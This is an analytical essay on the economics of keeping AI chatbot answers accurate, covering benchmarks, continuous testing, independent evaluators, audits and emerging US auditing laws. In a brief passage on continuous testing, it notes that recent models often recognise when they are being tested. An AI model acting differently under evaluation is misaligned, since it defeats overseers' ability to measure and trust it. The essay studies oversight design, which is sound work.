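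Daily repetition gives Full Fact a good chance of noticing when an answer changes, but it can't make up for having so few questions. Ten weeks of daily answers come to 1,540 per model, all on the same 22 subjects. If a model consistently got three of them wrong, its error rate would be 14% on these questions. Even if Full Fact had picked them at random from everything people ask, the rate for all questions could plausibly be from 3% to 35%. Full Fact also publishes its questions and model answers, so anyone can challenge the marking. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* presents this openness as central to the project. As with any public test, though, later rounds will need some new questions.

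### Restoring the chance of detection

The gap weakens the deterrence condition because a benchmark raises the chance of detection only for cuts that show up under its conditions. In the usual figures, skimping saves the developer 2, and being caught loses it 10. If the developer skimps on the model before launch and a benchmark has a 95% chance of exposing this, the expected loss is 9.5, which exceeds the saving. If it instead waits until the results are out and then reduces the reasoning effort in its app, only users can discover the change. If they check 2% of answers and errors come to light only through checking, the expected loss is 0.2, well below the saving. The benchmark has therefore shifted the incentive to skimp to a part of the product it doesn't cover.

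Continuous testing of the product would close much of this gap. Suppose an evaluator puts 500 new questions to the public app every week, and 10% of its answers are normally wrong. An average week would have 50 errors, and the evaluator raises an alarm at 65 or more. Chance alone would trigger the alarm about once a year. If the developer let the error rate rise to 15%, the alarm would go off in about nine weeks out of ten. With a 90% chance of detection, a loss of just over 2.2 if caught is enough to deter the developer from seeking a saving of 2.

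Such a test would also give developers more reason to test their live products often for unintentional faults, because they would expect an outsider to publish a bad result within days. Anthropic took about five weeks to find and fix its problems in 2025.

The alarm works only for cuts that affect many subjects. If 25 of the 500 questions concern benefits and the error rate on those jumps from 10% to 50%, the total rises from 50 errors to 60, which usually isn't enough to trigger it. To detect that jump, the evaluator would have to count errors on benefits separately. Even then, it would miss a rise from 10% to 20%, which adds only two or three errors. To catch smaller cuts, the evaluator needs a few hundred questions on each subject that matters.

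The tests must also resemble ordinary use. A developer that recognises an evaluator's account can give it better service, so evaluators should use ordinary accounts on both free and paid plans. The model may also react to being tested, since recent models often recognise tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute has examined this trend in work such as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The evidence comes mainly from tests of behaviour, such as whether a model breaks rules. There is much less evidence that models answer factual questions more accurately when they recognise a test.

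Automated questions, however frequent, don't reproduce the difficulties that Bean and colleagues found, such as users forgetting to mention a symptom. An evaluator could add a smaller test with people after each major change to a product. The evaluator might ask a few hundred carers to use a chatbot to find out what they are entitled to, and then compare their conclusions with those of a welfare adviser who knows their circumstances.

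## What independent evaluation adds, and whether buyers can use it

A *third-party evaluator* is an outside organisation that tests a developer's systems and reports the results. Its tests raise the chance that somebody will notice if the developer cuts accuracy. But if users check less once an evaluator is testing, the developer may be no more likely to be caught than before.

### Adding an evaluator to the inspection game

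A small extension of the inspection game, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows how this could happen. The payoffs are the same as before (2 saved by skimping, 10 lost if caught, 1 for a check and 20 for a missed error), so skimping no longer brings a gain once the total chance of detection, *d*, reaches *e*/*R*, or 20%.

Suppose that an evaluator catches a share *a* of skimped answers and that users check a share *q*, independently of the evaluator. Then

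*d* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *q*,

and the developer is indifferent when

*q* = (*e*/*R* − *a*) / (1 − *a*).

If the evaluator catches 12% of skimping, *q* is 0.08/0.88, or about 9%. Without an evaluator it was 20%.

Accuracy doesn't improve because users end up checking less. Suppose the evaluator starts work while users are still checking 20% of answers. The chance of detection rises to about 30%, and the developer stops skimping. Errors become rarer, so checking is no longer worthwhile and users cut back. Once they check fewer than 9% of answers, the developer gains from skimping again, and errors increase until 5% of answers are wrong. As before, that rate depends only on the user's payoffs (1/20), which the evaluator has not changed.

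| Skimping the evaluator catches | Answers users check | Answers that are wrong | Answers that are wrong and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 6% | 15% | 5% | 4.3% |
| 12% | 9% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 18% | 2% | 5% | 4.9% |
| 21% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In this version of the game, an evaluator helps users only if it can completely replace their checking. Without an evaluator, users lose an average of 0.2 per answer by checking and 0.8 through errors they miss, for a total of 1. With an evaluator that catches 12%, they lose 0.09 by checking and 0.91 through missed errors, so the total is still 1. An evaluator that catches just over 20% meets the deterrence condition by itself, so the developer makes the effort even if nobody checks, and users' loss falls to 0.

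### When a weaker evaluator still helps

That result depends on some strong assumptions, including that all users are alike. In the earlier example, high-stakes users asked a tenth of the questions, and their checks were too few to stop skimping. Errors would rise to 50% before the other users, who lose only 2 from a wrong answer, also found checking worthwhile. An evaluator that catches 12% of skimping made no difference when users were identical, but here it lets the high-stakes users bring the total share caught as high as 20.8%. Errors then settle at 0.5%, the point where those users start to check, instead of rising to 50%.

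The result also depends on users checking less when errors become rarer, but the quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues suggested that many check out of habit. If users check 10% of answers whatever the error rate, adding an evaluator that catches 12% again raises total detection to 20.8%, and the developer stops skimping. If they check only 2%, total detection is about 14% and the developer still gains by skimping. The evaluator would then have to catch at least 18.4% to stop it.

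The developer's loss can also depend on who finds the error. An evaluator can publish a mistake that a user might have told nobody about. If publication raised the developer's loss from 10 to 17, an evaluator that caught 12% of skimping would deter it without users' help, since 0.12 × 17 is slightly more than 2. But publicity can have little effect. New York City kept its business chatbot running for about two years after reporters exposed its errors.

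Published results can even make users check more. In the earlier example, users did not check because they believed that 1% of answers were wrong, when the true figure was 15%. If an evaluator told them the true figure, they would expect a check to save them 3 on average and take only 1, so they would start checking.

### Competition against fact-checking

The crowding-out argument has a counterpart in research on news. *Reducing misinformation on social media* (Rentschler and Samad, 2026) compares competition between media firms with fact-checking by an outsider. In the model, a firm chooses how accurate its news is, and greater accuracy costs more. A reader sees how accurate the firm is, but not whether a particular story is true, and decides whether to share it. The firm earns more if the reader does.

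A firm without rivals chooses the lowest accuracy that the reader will accept. Suppose this is 70%. Now a fact-checker examines a share *f* of stories at random and deletes the false ones. If the firm's own accuracy is *A*, a story that reaches the reader is true with probability

*A* / (1 − *f* + *fA*).

If the fact-checker examines a quarter of all stories, the firm can let its own accuracy fall to about 64% and the reader will still get true stories 70% of the time, because the fact-checker's work replaces some of the firm's. Competition has the opposite effect. The reader shares only the more accurate firm's story, so each firm has a reason to be more accurate than the other.

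Rentschler and Samad tested these predictions with 201 students at Utah State University. In each of 20 rounds, a sender chose an accuracy between 50% and 100%. Accuracy of 50% was free, 75% cost $2.50 and 100% cost $10. A computer then generated a message that was true with that probability. The receiver saw the message and its accuracy and decided whether to accept it. Accepting earned the receiver $10 if the message was true and lost them $10 if it was false. The sender earned $10 whenever the receiver accepted.

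| Version of the game | Average accuracy chosen | False messages among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One sender | 74.3% | 24.8% |
| One sender, with fact-checking | 75.4% | 18.5% |
| Two senders | 81.1% | 17.6% |
| Two senders, with fact-checking | 78.7% | 15.7% |

Competition made senders choose greater accuracy. Fact-checking on its own had no significant effect on their choices, although receivers accepted fewer false messages because the fact-checker had deleted some. Receivers didn't lower their standards when they knew messages were being fact-checked, which may be why a single sender didn't cut its accuracy as the model predicts.

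Accuracy with two senders was lower when there was also a fact-checker, as the model predicts. But Rentschler and Samad give two different *p*-values for this comparison, 0.012 in one place and 0.189 in another, so the comparison is only weak evidence of crowding out.

The fact-checker also gave senders little reason to improve their accuracy. It examined only a quarter of messages, so a sender with 75% accuracy had about a 6% chance of losing any given message. Paying to replace lost messages added about 17 cents to the sender's expected costs, while raising accuracy to 80% would have cost an extra $1.10. Nobody learned which senders had produced false messages, so senders had no reputation to lose. Rentschler and Samad expect that fact-checking would improve accuracy if senders and receivers dealt with each other repeatedly.

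News firms, like AI developers, pay for accuracy in advance and earn money by attracting an audience. But a newspaper prints the same story for everyone, and rivals can examine it. A chatbot writes a separate answer for each user, so an evaluator has to ask its own questions and hope they are representative. Readers also often want news that suits their politics, a preference the experiment leaves out.

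The biggest difference between the experiment and ordinary chatbot use is that receivers in the experiment saw each sender's exact accuracy. Chatbot users could see something similar only if an evaluator measured accuracy and published the result. The experiment is therefore evidence that competition can work when users have a trusted accuracy score, but it provides little evidence about what competition would achieve without one.

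### Certification that only some users understand

Publishing a trustworthy score may not be enough if few people can interpret it. For example, a carer could easily mistake the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis publishes for the share of answers that are wrong. The preprint *AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) models a market in which certification is always truthful but only a share λ of users understands it.

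Two developers each choose between a basic model and a more reliable one. The reliable model makes fewer errors, which is worth *v* to a user, but it is slower, which reduces that benefit by ℓ. It also costs *c* more per user to run, and the developer must pay a fixed cost to build it. (Here *c* is not the cost of a check.) All users notice the delay, but only those who understand the certification take the greater reliability into account. Users also prefer one developer or the other for other reasons, such as a familiar interface, and *t* measures the strength of these preferences.

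If neither developer upgrades, each earns *t*/2. If one does, it earns

(3*t* + λ*v* − ℓ − *c*)² / 18*t*

before fixed costs. This is more than *t*/2 only if λ*v* exceeds ℓ + *c*, so upgrading can pay only if

λ > (ℓ + *c*) / *v*.

Suppose that *t* = 1, *v* = 1, ℓ = 0.1 and *c* = 0.2, and that the developer spends nothing on certification to raise λ. An upgrade can then be profitable only if more than 30% of users understand the certification.

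| Users who understand | Price of the reliable model | Its market share | Developer's profit before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | 47% | 0.436 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 60% | 1.30 | 55% | 0.605 |
| 100% | 1.43 | 62% | 0.761 |

The reliable model would serve every user better, whether or not they understood the certification. It is worth 0.9 more to them after allowing for the delay, and costs only 0.2 more to run. But if just 10% of users understand the certification, upgrading lowers a developer's profit from 0.5 to 0.436, even before the cost of building the model.

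Fixed costs make the problem worse. Suppose 60% of users understand and building the reliable model costs 0.2. An upgrade raises the developer's profit by only 0.105 before that cost, so neither developer upgrades. Yet one upgrade would be worth about 0.38 to users and developers together, well above the 0.2 it costs. Zhang, Li and Bao call this a quality trap.

A developer can also pay to make its certification easier to understand. Suppose that 10% of users understand it at the outset, and that raising this share by *x* costs *x*²/2. The most profitable choice is to raise it to 45%. That is above the 30% threshold, but the developer's profit after paying for certification is 0.49, less than the 0.5 it would earn by not upgrading. If certification cost half as much, the developer would raise the share to 90% and earn 0.56. An evaluator whose ratings people already recognise could have a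 similar effect, because each developer would no longer have to explain its own certificate.

The share of users whose chatbot is chosen by someone who understands the certification can be larger than the share who read technical reports, because a welfare adviser or an employer can choose for many people. But as with attentive buyers, users who don't understand the certification would gain much less if the developer could sell them a different product.

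### Choosing from a pool of good and bad AI systems

A simple label might reach more people than an audit report. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use such labels in a simulated market with some "lemons", the economist's term for bad products that buyers can't tell from good ones.

The 330 participants made 30 decisions each. They decided whether photographs showed skin cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each time, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a lemon 15%. Each right answer earned 30 coins. After each decision, participants learned whether it was right, but they couldn't stay with a system that had worked because the ten systems then changed.

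Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy label of roughly 65% or 90%. Every good system had the higher label, but so did a third of the lemons. These lemons scored well in tests but did badly in use because their training data was poor. The label could therefore overstate accuracy in use, as a benchmark score can.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a random system is right | Chance that one with the higher label is right | Extra coins per ten decisions with labels |
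|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 (not significant) |

The probabilities follow from the design, and the last column gives the measured effect. Labels didn't significantly change how often people delegated, but those who delegated chose better systems. With three lemons in the pool, this added about 1.2 right answers in every ten. With nine lemons, three of the four systems with the higher label were bad, and people would usually have done better to delegate to none of the ten. An imperfect label is therefore most useful when most of the products are good.

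Another 30 participants saw the quality of each system's training data as well as its accuracy, which was enough to identify the one good system in a pool with nine lemons. They rarely picked a lemon and earned far more than people without labels. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, and earned about a fifth less than they would have by always using the good system.

Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. A pool in which nine out of ten systems were bad might also discourage people from using the tenth. The experiment didn't test full disclosure in a better pool, and 30 people are too few to settle the matter.

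For a developer deciding whether to invest in accuracy, the low delegation rate may matter less than which system people chose. Full disclosure strongly rewarded quality because nearly all the business went to the good system, even though people made many decisions without AI. With accuracy labels alone, a lemon that scored well in tests could win some of that business. The sellers were simulated and could not respond to these incentives. Real developers might improve their products or find ways to get the higher label without improving them.

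### Hygiene grades for restaurants

Los Angeles County offers evidence on how sellers respond to a published grade. Its inspectors had checked restaurant kitchens for years, but diners normally didn't see the results. In November 1997 a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. The county reacted within weeks, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a letter grade on a standard card. Cities in the county could decide whether to make restaurants display the card in the window.

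Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection results, sales tax records and hospital admissions before and after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant earned about 5% more with an A than with a B. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

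Hygiene scores improved almost as much where restaurants could choose whether to show the card as where they had to. One possible reason is that diners assume a restaurant showing no card got a poor grade, so most restaurants prefer to show theirs. But Jin and Leslie warn that owners may also have been preparing for their city to make display compulsory, as most cities did by the end of 1998.

Later research casts doubt on whether the grades reduced illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before Los Angeles introduced grades. As the outbreak subsided, illness fell faster in Southern California than in the rest of the state, which made the grades look effective. The researchers found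 a similar "effect" when they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading policy.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their finding that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but conceded that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) responded in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioning whether one county's grades could have affected the whole region so quickly.

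Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, but the dispute over illness still affects how we should read the scores. Scores can rise because kitchens become cleaner or because inspectors become more generous once a low grade can hurt a business. Jin and Leslie had relied on the fall in illness to show that kitchens really were cleaner. Without it, their case depends more on the revenue figures, which show that owners had a reason to clean their kitchens but not that they did so.

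Later evidence from New York City is more encouraging. According to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg found that *Salmonella* infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state in the five years after the city introduced grades, compared with the five years before. But this study also compares one place with its surroundings, so a local outbreak or other change could have affected the result.

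Grades seem to improve quality beyond what reputation achieves alone. In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, Jin and Leslie (2009) found that chain restaurants had a stronger incentive to be clean, and that the number of repeat customers in an area also affected hygiene. Posted grades still brought a significant improvement. Franchise owners tended to rely on the chain's good name without doing their share to maintain it. A company that builds a chatbot on a famous developer's model might be tempted to rely on the developer's name in the same way.

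An AI grade could be as simple as a restaurant hygiene card and as well placed, since an app can show it just before someone asks a question. The inspection would be harder to copy, because a dirty kitchen affects most of the menu, whereas a chatbot can be reliable on code and poor on welfare benefits. A single letter would hide the differences that matter most to a carer. Separate grades for medicine, law and benefits would be more informative but would take more of the user's attention. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, point out that little is known about what people learn even from the simple grades regulators already use.

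### Whether commentators will investigate

Los Angeles County could send its own inspectors, but where no public body tests chatbots, the job may fall to journalists, bloggers and other commentators, who have their own reasons to investigate or not. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir et al., 2025) models four groups: developers, users, regulators and commentators. In each group, people tend to copy whoever is doing best, so successful strategies spread. The model concerns safety in general, but its logic also applies to accuracy.

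A commentator can pay a cost *k* to investigate a developer and give a correct recommendation, or save the money and guess. A guess is wrong with probability *w*. The commentator gains *b* in reputation from a correct recommendation and loses *h* from a wrong one, but only if users pay attention. If a share *y* of users follows recommendations, the commentator earns *yb* − *k* on average by investigating and *y*[(1 − *w*)*b* − *wh*] by guessing. Investigating pays when the difference is positive:

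*y* × *w* × (*b* + *h*) > *k*.

In the paper's numerical examples, guesses are wrong half the time and a wrong recommendation loses the commentator 1. If a correct one earns 1 and every user listens, the left-hand side is 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1, so commentators investigate if it costs them 0.5 but not if it costs 5. At a cost of 5, they would investigate only if a correct recommendation earned them more than 9.

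Balabanova and colleagues' model predicts that when commentators always investigate developers, developers will make safe products even without an effective regulator, because users reject unsafe ones. In this best case, the commentators' investigations replace users' own checking. But when the reputational rewards are too small to justify the resources that investigating takes, the model predicts that accurate reporting collapses and unsafe products spread. The researchers also had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the four roles, and those playing commentators also investigated when the reputational benefit was high enough.

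Commentators could also investigate whether regulators are doing their job. In the model, this supports accuracy less directly, because developers then behave well only if the regulator can punish them. It may still be useful if regulators are easier to investigate than the systems they oversee.

Under this condition, commentators will probably look for errors that interest many readers. A story about election answers interests millions of voters, so the reputational reward is large, and several organisations tested chatbots before the American midterms of November 2026. Few people would read a story about Guardian's Allowance, although testing chatbots' answers about it might take as much work. Cheaper testing would help most with such neglected subjects. If software could generate the questions and compare the answers with gov.uk at a tenth of the previous cost, an audience a tenth as large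 could make the work worthwhile.

The paper keeps the chance of a wrong guess, *w*, fixed, but in practice it would probably fall as products improved. Suppose a correct recommendation earns 5, a wrong one loses 1, every user listens and an investigation costs 0.5. If only 5% of chatbots are unreliable, a commentator who recommends every chatbot without testing it will be wrong 5% of the time. Investigating earns 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 more than guessing, which is less than the 0.5 it costs. Commentators stop investigating, and developers can skimp until about 8% of chatbots are unreliable, when investigating becomes worthwhile again. Like users in the inspection game, commentators check less when products are reliable. Someone would have to pay an evaluator to keep testing even when it expects to find nothing wrong.

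## Who pays evaluators, what they may inspect and what a bad result costs

Developers have the money to pay for constant testing, and they control the systems that need it. But an evaluator that relies on a developer for fees or access has a reason to be lenient. Even an honest, unfavorable report won't deter skimping unless the developer loses something from it. In the deterrence condition, the evaluator's independence and access affect the chance of detection, *d*, and the loss, *R*, is what the developer loses from an unfavorable report.

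### Four tests of independence

We can judge an evaluator's independence by asking who pays it, who chooses it, who controls what it publishes and who grants it access. The table applies these questions to four kinds of evaluator.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who chooses it | Who controls publication | Who grants access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark company (Artificial Analysis) | Companies that buy its research and private tests | It decides what to test | The company itself | Nobody for public models, the developer for unreleased ones |
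| Fact-checking charity (Full Fact) | Donors and partners, which have included Google and Meta | It decides what to test | The charity itself | Nobody, since it tests public models |
| Contracted safety evaluator (such as METR) | Donors, and in some cases developers | The developer | Both sides, under a contract | The developer |
| Government institute (CAISI in the United States) | Taxpayers | The government | The government | The developer, by voluntary agreement |

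None of these evaluators passes every test. Artificial Analysis and Full Fact can publish a bad result without a developer's permission, but they mostly see only what customers see. METR has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits, and it needs developers' cooperation to examine anything that isn't public.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is in a similar position. According to the consultancy EY, several leading developers agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access to models before release. The public can't easily tell what such reviews involve. In September, a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged the president to release the government's framework for reviewing advanced models.

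When developers set the terms, evaluators' access can be limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators usually work under confidential contracts and rarely get more than a few weeks. Developers have changed models during an evaluation or, when their servers were overloaded, substituted weaker ones without saying so. Companies often won't rule out training on the evaluator's questions, which could contaminate the next test.

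Evaluators can avoid these terms by using ordinary accounts, but some kinds of testing break a developer's terms of service, and the developer could then suspend the account or sue. Brundage and colleagues want developers and lawmakers to protect researchers who test in good faith and follow agreed rules.

An *auditor* judges non-public systems or records against a stated standard, and could find out things about accuracy that no outside test reveals. For example, internal records might show that the developer released a cheaper model knowing that it made twice as many errors on benefit questions. An auditor could also see how many free users get the cheaper model.

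### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain polluting plants there had to choose and pay an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants.

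Under the changed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff then repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' reports. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

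The old auditors had access to the chimneys but reported only about seven cases in every 59, so access alone wasn't enough. If an AI auditor discovered 90% of skimping but reported the same share of what it found, it would report about 11% of all skimping, roughly half of the 20% needed in the inspection game. Reporting a quarter of the cases it discovered would be enough.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or the repeated measurements. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than accuracy, because two inspectors can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, while two AI evaluators may reasonably choose different questions. And the plants faced a regulator that punished the worst polluters, so honest reports had consequences. An AI developer may have less to fear from an honest report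 about benefit questions.

### Credit ratings and the auditor's reputation

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but in the early 1970s the large agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages, and later had to downgrade them.

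The usual defence of having borrowers pay for their own ratings is that a rater depends on its reputation, because no borrower would pay for ratings that investors didn't believe. The same argument applies to AI auditors. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such audits, cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron.

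Klein and Leffler's reasoning about honest sellers shows when this threat is strong enough to keep an auditor honest. Suppose keeping a client is worth $500,000 to an auditor, and a flattering report has a 5% chance of being exposed. The auditor then needs at least $10 million of future business at stake for honesty to pay. A large accounting firm has far more than that, but a new AI evaluator with twenty employees may not. Clients can also punish an auditor immediately for an honest report, but the public may take years to react to a dishonest one.

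The history of credit ratings suggests that concern for reputation only partly restrains raters. Moody's started charging borrowers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's gave higher ratings between those dates. The difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged borrowers too. Higher ratings aren't necessarily wrong, but the timing suggests that charging borrowers influenced them.

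Competition between credit rating agencies doesn't necessarily make ratings more accurate. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Borrowers who can choose among several agencies may pick the most generous one, and AI developers could do the same with auditors.

AI auditors would also have very few clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions become concerned when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. If an auditor worked only for the six companies that signed the White House's AI accord in September 2026, and each paid the same amount, each would supply almost 17% of the auditor's fees.

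### The proposals in Frontier AI Auditing

Brundage and colleagues propose regular audits of the companies that make the most advanced AI systems. Auditors would check each company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. The proposal has four levels of assurance, which indicate how far readers can rely on the auditor's conclusions.

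| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, with a little internal information | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months | Several systems, internal documents and staff from different teams | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages | Several million dollars a year |
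| 4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor relies largely on the company's statements about what it can't inspect itself. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. The second check would address one of the main reasons accuracy in use differs from accuracy in tests. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to catch deliberate deception, but nobody could yet carry them out when the proposal appeared in January 2026. The proposal recommended level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

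An audit's conclusions would also expire when the system changed. For example, a certificate for Claude Code that specified high reasoning effort would have lapsed on the day in March 2026 when Anthropic lowered the default. Customers would have had a warning even if they hadn't noticed worse answers.

On payment, Brundage and colleagues say only that a fee should never depend on the result and that companies shouldn't keep paying their own auditors indefinitely. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator, large customers or an industry levy could pay instead. They don't choose between these options, because there is little evidence beyond a few studies, but they want progress by the end of 2026.

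If developers earned $50 billion a year from chatbots, a levy of 0.01% would raise $5 million a year, enough for two tests of 3,000 specialist medical questions at the earlier estimate of $2.1 million each. A central fund could also pay for tests of questions that interest neither developers nor journalists, such as those about Guardian's Allowance.

Finally, the proposal calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. These inspections would provide a check on auditors, as repeated measurements did in Gujarat. Several of the people behind the proposal work for evaluators that would gain business from it. That is a reason to look carefully at its claims about demand, but it is consistent with the proposal's concern about who pays.

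### How far the proposals have got

By December 2026, developers and American states had taken up the idea of outside audits but had done much less about who pays for them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies set no date for finishing the audits.

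The accord also doesn't specify who is qualified to carry out the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and an auditor might even approve controls it had helped design. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does omit these requirements.

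An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires developers of the most powerful models to have an independent audit every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Audits start on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors must have suitable expertise and be free of certain conflicts of interest, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and give the report to the state.

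The Illinois law handles publication well because a developer can't simply withhold a bad report. It is weaker on the choice of auditor, since the developer still hires its own, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment.

Other states are developing rules for the auditors themselves. According to Transparency Coalition, California passed one law to develop standards for auditors and another to set up a public register that they must be on to sell AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June 2026 discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives, included a section on independent verification.

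These measures are closer to the proposed accreditation scheme than to a new way of paying evaluators. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* still described safety claims as resting entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they had selected. It proposed a clearinghouse to provide both accreditation and funding.

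### Audits of safety and audits of accuracy

Most of these audits would not examine whether a chatbot answers everyday questions correctly. The Illinois audit covers compliance with a law about catastrophic risks, and the six companies' pledges concern safety controls. When developers give outsiders private access, the tests concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on whether models deceive people.

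*Frontier AI Auditing* is a little broader. It mentions false medical information as a failure that developers must prevent, and its category of unintended behaviour includes harm from an unreliable system. But it focuses on serious harm. Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with 300 recent AI incidents and set aside those that did little damage, such as invented citations in a book about machine learning.

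A safety audit would probably overlook a chatbot error that made five thousand carers each miss a benefit, because no single loss would look like a serious incident, even though the total might be several million pounds. The developer could get excellent marks from the auditor while its chatbot continued to misstate the rules, and users might check less because of the good report.

An auditor that verifies which model customers get, and notices when a developer changes it, could also check the model's accuracy and notice when that changes, at little extra cost. It would need a standard for accuracy, such as a maximum error rate for each subject, and a supply of new questions. The evaluator of benefit answers described earlier could provide both, and the auditor could confirm that the developer hadn't given the evaluator's test accounts special treatment.

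### The case against outside audits

The most obvious objection to audits is their cost, which falls hardest on small companies. A level 2 audit at $1 million costs one cent per user for a chatbot with 100 million users, but $50 per customer for a start-up with 20,000. Desai worries that expensive audits would shut smaller developers out. If developers needed an audit to sell to hospitals or governments, the largest might welcome the requirement because it kept out smaller rivals, and weaker competition could undo some of the gain in accuracy. The Illinois law avoids much of this by exempting companies with revenue below $500 million, but the exemption leaves their customers without an audit.

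Developers also have legitimate secrets. An auditor might leak a model's weights or carry one client's methods to another. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on monitored computers or on the developer's premises, as lawyers and accountants do before a merger. These precautions make audits more expensive and the auditor's work harder for others to check. Cooley warns that audit reports could also become evidence against the developer in court. A developer who fears this has a reason to write less down, which would leave the auditor with less to inspect.

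Standards may also come too late. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. If a standard takes two years to write and developers replace their models every few months, auditors will spend much of their time checking for outdated problems. A standard that required only accuracy tests on recent, representative questions would stay relevant longer than a list of approved benchmarks, but it would leave auditors more room to be lenient.

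The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A developer might use a narrow audit to show a court that it had been careful. This objection is the hardest to answer with more money, because a competent and honest audit could still leave out the errors that matter. The remedy is to publish the audit's scope with its result, though people who never read audit reports would depend on someone else to notice what was missing.

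These objections are weaker against tests of public products, which expose no secrets and don't require the developer to pay. If the goal is accurate answers about benefits, testing every popular chatbot weekly would probably do more good per pound than auditing one company in depth. Audits are more useful for finding out why accuracy fell and whether the developer knew.

### Lost sales and lost contracts

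Suppose an evaluator publishes a trustworthy report that a chatbot gets 30% of questions about benefits wrong. If lost sales are the only penalty, the report puts pressure on the developer only if attentive buyers, or people who choose on others' behalf, act on it. It may also lead developers to focus on whichever result gets the most publicity, such as a single overall score.

A government that buys AI can check its accuracy on behalf of millions of people. It knows the rules about its own benefits, can afford to test, and can write an accuracy requirement into the contract. If an assistant for carers had to get 95% of benefit questions right before the developer received its final payment, the developer would lose money by skimping on accuracy, even if no carer ever checked an answer.

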